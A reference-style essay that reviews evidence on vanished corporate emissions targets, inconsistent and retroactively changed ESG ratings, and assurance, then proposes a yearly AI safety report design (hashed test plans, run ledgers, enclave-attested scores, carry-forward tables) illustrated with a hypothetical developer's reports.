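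Among the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 88 (12%) had missed their targets. If 63.2% of all 320 disappeared companies also missed theirs, there were about 202 hidden failures, and the true failure rate was about 28%. This is a rough estimate, since companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

#### Who noticed

Very few people heard about the failures.

| | Achieved (633) | Failed (88) | Disappeared (320) |
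|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies whose outcome appeared in the news | 48 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves.

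The news counts may be somewhat low because the researchers searched for keywords in headlines and would have overlooked articles that mentioned a missed target only in the text. But the same limitation applied to successes, which appeared in the news 16 times as often as failures.

Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that missed their targets had no significant fall in their share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of their press coverage compared with companies that met them. Nor did shareholders submit significantly more environmental proposals. Yet companies' environmental ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face little penalty for missing it.

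The three failures that reached the news were those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the news articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused these outcomes. But if they did, Kraft Heinz and FedEx were penalized for admitting failure, while companies that quietly dropped their targets were not.

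Companies have since made many more promises. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025.

### Six ratings of the same company

Few investors read hundreds of sustainability reports. Many instead buy ESG ratings from firms that condense the reports and other information into a score. Companies would find it harder to drop old promises if these rating firms followed up on them, but the raters don't even agree on which companies are doing well.

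Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six firms' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between firms' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. Credit ratings have a correlation of 0.99. Credit raters all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, whereas ESG has no agreed definition.

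To find out why the ratings differed, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement among three causes.

| Cause | Share of the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One firm judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One firm considers lobbying and another ignores it |
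| Weight | 6% | Both consider lobbying, but one gives it more importance |

How much of the disagreement is attributed to measurement and how much to scope depends partly on how the researchers grouped the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had no indicators in common, and scope would have accounted for all the disagreement. However, they got similar results when they used categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board.

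They also found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A rater's general impression of a company may influence its judgment of particular facts, but the effect could also come from how raters organise their work.

### Past scores that changed

A sustainability rating from 2015 should at least stay the same, so that investors can later check whether it was useful. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found that Refinitiv, a large ratings provider, had repeatedly changed its old scores.

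Refinitiv announced one of these changes, a new scoring method that it introduced in April 2020 and applied to past years as well. It began weighting indicators differently for each industry, and it gave companies 0 instead of 0.5 when they didn't answer certain yes-or-no questions. The median score for 2011–2017 fell by 18%, and the environmental part of the score by 44%. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth under the old method stayed there under the new one.

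Refinitiv didn't announce the later changes. The researchers downloaded the scores for 2011–2017 on 9 February 2021 and again on 23 March. Between the two downloads, 86% of the scores changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of companies. Most of the changes were small, and at least 98% of the scores in each top group stayed in that group.

Many of the small changes may have an innocent explanation. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, which show where a company stands relative to others, so correcting one company's data can slightly change many other companies' scores. But Refinitiv had told users in March 2020 that it would not change scores more than three years old.

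Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect that the provider had a commercial motive for rewriting the scores, because investors prefer ratings that predict which shares will do well. The original environmental and social scores didn't predict returns. Under the new method, companies that scored one standard deviation above average later returned 0.94 percentage points more per year. Companies whose shares had done well in a given year also tended to get better scores for that year in the rewritten data. This is consistent with a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, since the new method had another plausible purpose.

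The researchers could detect the changes only because they had saved old copies. In January 2021, Refinitiv began offering the original scores as an additional subscription. Countries, by contrast, can't recalculate their greenhouse gas inventories without disclosing it.

### What assurance adds

The EU also requires companies to have an independent professional check their sustainability reports. Assurance has two main levels. An assurer giving *limited assurance* mostly interviews staff and looks for implausible figures, then states that it found no sign of a serious error. An assurer giving *reasonable assurance*, the level company accounts normally get, tests the company's controls and traces figures to the original records, then states that the report is accurate in all important respects.

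Suppose a company reports that its emissions fell from 12,000 to 10,000 tonnes. An assurer providing limited assurance might ask why and accept the answer that a factory closed. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would probably also check the fuel bills, and might discover that the company had instead moved the factory to a subsidiary that the report left out.

The EU has dropped its plan for a possible move from limited to reasonable assurance. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* notes that the Commission must adopt standards for limited assurance by July 2027.

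When an assurer finds an old error, the company may restate the earlier figure. Frequent restatements are not necessarily a bad sign, since a company that never restates anything may have nobody checking its figures. Assurance of this year's figures won't reveal that a target has disappeared from the report unless the assurer compares the report with earlier ones.

Insiders can also expose misleading claims. In 2021 Desiree Fixler, the former head of sustainability at the German fund manager DWS, said publicly that the company had exaggerated how widely it used ESG criteria in its investments. In 2023 the SEC fined DWS's American subsidiary $19 million after finding that it had misled investors by claiming to follow particular ESG policies that it had not fully carried out. The subsidiary settled without admitting or denying the findings.

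Prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS another €25 million in 2025 over claims that it was a leader in ESG and that ESG was part of its "DNA". Outsiders can't test claims this vague, but investigators could compare them with the company's internal records.

### Compulsory figures without common definitions

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that greater ESG disclosure led raters to disagree more rather than less. They followed the same companies over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result. They also compared the change in disagreement at companies that governments had newly required to disclose with the change at other companies.

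Refinitiv's old method suggests one way that more disclosure could lead raters to disagree more. If a company doesn't answer a question, a rater may fill the gap with a standard value. Once the company publishes a real figure, each rater has to decide whether it is good, and they may use different criteria. This disagreement isn't entirely bad, because agreement based on missing information is worth little. But it means a law requiring more figures won't by itself make companies easier to compare.

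Compulsory reporting didn't stop emissions targets from disappearing either. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure and at 22% of companies elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that claims of success are less reliable where there is no regulation. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the laws caused more targets to disappear.

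California could get similar results if it required AI developers to publish a rate of unsafe answers without defining "unsafe". Halden might count only complete instructions for an attack and report 2%, while a competitor counts any useful hint and reports 6%. If Halden narrowed its definition the next year, its rate could fall to 1% with no change in the model. Both companies would have obeyed the law and reported honestly, but readers would probably conclude that Halden was safer and improving.

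Jiang and colleagues could count the vanished targets because CDP's voluntary questionnaire had asked companies about their targets year after year. But CDP asked which targets were active in the reporting year, so a company could drop one by not listing it. That would have been much harder if CDP had named the company's earlier target on the form and asked what had happened to it.

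## A yearly AI safety report designed to expose errors

The yearly safety report described below is this reference's own design. It has seven parts, including a form that repeats the previous year's promises. Each part comes from a case in which a similar feature exposed an error or its absence hid one, but nobody has tried all seven together. A developer would file the report with an independent registry, which would publish it, keep every version and return incomplete forms.

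| Part | What the developer files | What it exposes | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | A dated list of planned tests, each with a pass mark | Missing results, moved pass marks | Prospective registration of clinical trials |
| Test ledger | An entry for every run of every test, reported or not | Selective reporting | The 27 variants Meta tested privately before Llama 4 |
| Fixed fields | The same facts about each test, with a coded reason for any gap | Omissions | STREAM's checklist, and notation keys in greenhouse gas inventories |
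| Carry-forward table | An answer to each of last year's figures and promises, which the registry copies onto the form | Promises that disappear | Companies' vanished emissions targets |
| Overlap year | Results under both the old and the new method | Improvements that come only from the new method | Recalculation in greenhouse gas inventories |
| Correction log | The old text, new text, date and reason for each change | Quiet edits | Change logs on system cards |
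| Incident reconciliation | A table explaining any gap between public and confidential counts | Different accounts for different audiences | The 80 and 27 incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI |

The aim is to turn important statements into verifiable claims, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence.

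A plan needs enough detail to stop the developer from choosing methods later. When Thomas and colleagues registered their experiment on future models, they fixed the data, 11 test configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the result that would count as a false finding. The fixed fields for each result can follow STREAM, with two additions from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) for the number of queries the testers were allowed and the cases they excluded. Another field should record whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the entry. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that researchers make stronger claims only when others can verify more of the work.

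The overlap year matters because small changes of method can change a score substantially. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and graded each format differently. The open-ended version raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on a test of bias and by 19.6 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. No single conversion factor would fit all three tests, so a developer that changes its method has to run both versions.

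### Committing to a secret plan

A developer can commit to a test plan without revealing it by publishing the plan's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 code to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same code.

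Halden could use a hash as follows:

1. In January, Halden writes down its 200 hacking requests, the number of attempts, the grading rules and a pass mark of 5%.
2. It adds a long random number to the file. Without this, someone who knew most of the plan could hash one guess after another until the codes matched.
3. It calculates the hash and sends it to the registry, which publishes the code with the date.
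4. In December, Halden gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the file since January.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, locked the prompts, predictions and pass criteria for a set of physics tests in much this way. Software recalculated the hash whenever someone saved a change to the project and rejected any undeclared edit. If Zhang found a real flaw in a criterion, the corrected plan became a new version and the original stayed in place. However, Zhang kept the hashes in the project's own repository, and the owner of a repository can usually rewrite its history. Because an AI developer may have something to hide, it should have to deposit its hashes with someone else.

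A matching hash proves only that the file is the same and existed by the registered date. Halden might have run the test before January, ignored the plan afterwards or invented the result. It could also register ten versions of the plan, with pass marks from 1% to 10%, and later reveal whichever one suited the result. The registry can prevent this by accepting one hash per numbered test and requiring Halden to show the auditor every file at the end of the year. Even then, the hashes can't show that Halden ran no other tests.

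### An entry for every run

Without a ledger, readers can't correct a score for selective reporting, because they don't know how many attempts the developer made or how similar the attempts were. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that similarity matters. Near-identical variants of a model get near-identical scores, so picking the best of them gains little. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants called for the same correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

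They therefore calculated how many undisclosed variants a developer could have tested before its model's published lead stopped being statistically significant. On one version of a public leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were not significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. The third-placed model's lead was significant if its developer had tested one variant, but not if it had tested three or more. With a ledger, readers could see how many variants the developer actually tested.

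Software should open the ledger entry when a run starts, before anyone knows the result. The entry would record the test, the model version, the time, the number of trials and, later, the result or the reason someone stopped the run. It should also identify the test code. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log records the code version and whether the code had unsaved changes. That study found that faults in the test had produced false verdicts about an unchanged model. A developer that discovers a fault can use such a log to find every result the fault affected.

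Hashes can protect the ledger too. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and Halden sends the newest hash to the registry every week. If Halden deletes the entry for run 112, the hash stored in the entry for run 113 no longer matches the entry before it. Halden could repair the chain by rewriting all the later entries, but the new hashes would not match those already sent to the registry.

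Brundage and colleagues recommended audit trails of this kind in 2020 and compared them to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft. Unlike a flight recorder, which an airliner carries on every flight, the ledger would miss any test that Halden's staff ran on a computer that isn't connected to it.

### Proof that a score came from a particular model

The ledger could still contain invented results. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's operator should be unable to read or alter. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.

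Halden could then not report a failure rate of 1.9% if the signed figure was 8%, but it could still test a safer model than the one it sells. Schnabl and colleagues address this by also running the customers' model in an enclave, so customers can check that its hash matches the tested model's. Companies have begun to offer something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that a Microsoft service publishes which versions of a model and its instructions may run in its enclaves.

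The 2025 prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of only about 1–3% on a well-configured system and 30–40% on poorly configured ones. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They did not measure the time needed to start an enclave or obtain its signed statement.

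*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used the method on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It tested the model on private questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, without showing Google the questions or MLCommons the model. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five sample questions.

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's protection can fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together. In their test, Google owned both the model and the cloud service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that enclaves have trended towards low running costs, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attack. A developer that tests models in its own data centre has unrestricted physical access to the hardware, so an enclave hosted elsewhere would give stronger evidence.

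Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip. They prove mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveal nothing else about it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used them in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with secret weights had earned its stated score. Schnabl and colleagues say this approach is orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

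### Halden's reports for 2027 and 2028

Halden files its first report for 2027. In January 2028 it registers 40 tests for the year, and in December it reports results for 31 of them. Readers can see from the plan that nine are missing, and Halden must give a reason for each in the report's fixed fields.

| Halden's reason | Tests | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 3 | Halden stopped selling its image generator, as anyone can confirm |
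| Included elsewhere | 2 | Readers find both results within a larger test |
| Confidential | 2 | The auditor has seen the results and confirms that the model passed |
| Not run | 1 | The ledger contains a completed run from 6 May |
| Blank | 1 | The registry returns the form |

The run on 6 May had a failure rate of 8%, above the 5% maximum for a pass. Halden has to replace "not run" with "failed", and the correction log keeps both answers. The developer can't blame a misunderstanding about which tests it meant to publish, because it chose the list itself.

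Halden also reports that its model's failure rate on hacking requests fell from 10% in 2027 to 5% in 2028. During the year it changed its scoring rule so that only complete instructions for an attack count as failures. Because 2028 is an overlap year, Halden must score that year's answers under both rules. The failure rate under the old rule is 9%, so the new rule accounts for four of the five percentage points of the reported drop. If Halden kept the 2027 answers, it should rescore them under the new rule too, since the gap between the rules may differ across models.

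In 2027 Halden promised that an outside team would test every new model for sabotage. Its draft for 2028 doesn't mention the promise. But the registry has already copied it onto the form, so Halden must mark it as kept, broken, changed or withdrawn. Halden chooses "withdrawn" and gives cost as the reason. The design can't make Halden keep its promise, but it does let customers know that Halden withdrew it.

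Halden's public report lists 12 incidents, while its confidential filings to the regulator list 30. The reconciliation shows how much of the difference comes from counting rules:

| Step | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Reported to the regulator | 30 |
| Minus incidents in internal tests that affected nobody outside Halden | −11 |
| Minus extra entries, because the regulator counts each affected company separately | −5 |
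| Expected public count | 14 |
| Actual public count | 12 |
| Unexplained | 2 |

The regulator matches the entries on the two lists and discovers that Halden left two leaks of customer data off the public one. Readers can tell that two incidents are unaccounted for without seeing the confidential list. The table would not include an incident that Halden hid from both the regulator and the public. Brundage and colleagues similarly pointed out in 2020 that a developer that shares incidents still needs some other way to show that it has shared them all.

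Halden makes one false claim that none of the rules expose: "We ran no other test of biological weapons risk in 2028." It paid a contractor in March to run a test that wasn't in the plan, and the model gave dangerously good answers. The contractor used its own computers, so the run doesn't appear in Halden's ledger or computing bill. All 40 hashes match and the chain of entries is intact. The claim is falsifiable, but an outsider would need an invoice or an employee willing to talk to refute it. A government institute might find the same dangerous ability with its own test, but that wouldn't show that Halden already knew.

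### What spot checks can catch

If an auditor checks a random share *q* of the entries in Halden's report and ledger, each false entry has a 1 − *q* chance of being missed. If *m* entries are false, the auditor misses all of them with probability about (1 − *q*)^*m*, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

| False entries | Chance of catching at least one when checking 10% of entries | Share to check for a 90% chance |
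|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

The formula slightly understates the chance of finding a false entry when an auditor checks a fixed number of entries. If 20 of 200 entries are false, an auditor who checks 20 has an 89% chance of finding at least one. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the auditor recognises every false entry it checks. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 88% in the table falls to 64%.

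Auditors should trace the results that decided a release and also check a new random sample of figures each year. If Halden repeats one false figure in the carry-forward table for five years, auditors who check a random 10% of the figures each year have a 41% chance of checking the false one at least once.

Penalties can partly make up for errors that go undetected. Suppose Halden expects to gain $2 million from one false entry and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If it cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter it. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

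Checking ledger entries can't reveal a run that has no entry. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this problem for AI training, where a government might want to know that a company had made no forbidden run. It proposes inspecting chips instead of the company's list. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the model in its memory, and the company would have to explain each hash by producing the records of a permitted run. A hash it couldn't explain would point to a hidden run.

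A formula much like the one above gives the number of inspections. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need about 24,300 chip checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run as large as GPT-3's within a month. For a run about 30 times as large, they would need 771. Most safety tests use far less computing power than either run, so chip inspections have little chance of finding Halden's hidden test. An auditor would do better to search contracts, payments and staff messages for tests missing from the ledger.

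### The costs of strict reporting

The most predictable drawback is paperwork. Reuel and colleagues warn that checklists take a lot of mental effort and duplicate work across teams, and note that people have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Software can copy the model version, settings and number of trials from the ledger, which would also prevent many copying errors. The written explanations take longer. Checking one test against STREAM's 28 items takes about five hours, so checking 40 tests would take 200 hours. If Halden gave full explanations only for the eight tests that decide a release, checking them would take 40 hours.

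Detailed reports can also leak hazardous information. Even the title of a test may reveal which pathogen worries a developer, so the public plan could list it as "biological test 7", with the real title kept in the hashed file. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, and giving regulators the full report and the public a redacted one. The registry could require the auditor to confirm each redaction.

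If developers must publish every failure, they have a reason to choose tests that are easy to pass. Halden could register 40 easy tests and pass them all without breaking a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own measures and criteria rather than accept the company's. For example, the auditor might choose ten of the 40 tests. Halden could also run each test of its safeguards on a version of the model with the safeguards removed. If that version passes too, the test is too easy to show that the safeguards work. Halden could check each test for a dangerous ability in a similar way, by running it on a model known to have that ability.

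The hardest problem to avoid is that developers become less candid. A developer that reports an incident bears the bad publicity alone, while all its competitors can learn from the report. Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a neutral third party collect incidents under a confidentiality agreement and remove the companies' names before publishing them. But readers can't check a particular developer's incident count against anonymous reports, so the third party would have to keep the names and do the comparison itself.

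Regulators can also make the penalties for concealing a problem larger than those for admitting it. They could waive or reduce the penalty for an error that a developer corrects before the auditor finds it, and punish a developer much more heavily for falsely reporting that a test was "not run" than for failing the test. Customers and journalists may still punish the developer that admits the most. The fixed questions reduce this risk a little, because competitors have to answer them too.

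The ledger might even discourage staff from looking for problems, because an engineer who suspects a new danger may decide not to test for it if a bad result will appear in the yearly report. Halden could let staff mark a run as exploratory when they start it. The public would see only the number of such runs, the auditor could read the details, and Halden could not use a good result from one as evidence that its model was safe. Halden would still have to tell the auditor about any serious danger that an exploratory run revealed, so some engineers would probably remain cautious.
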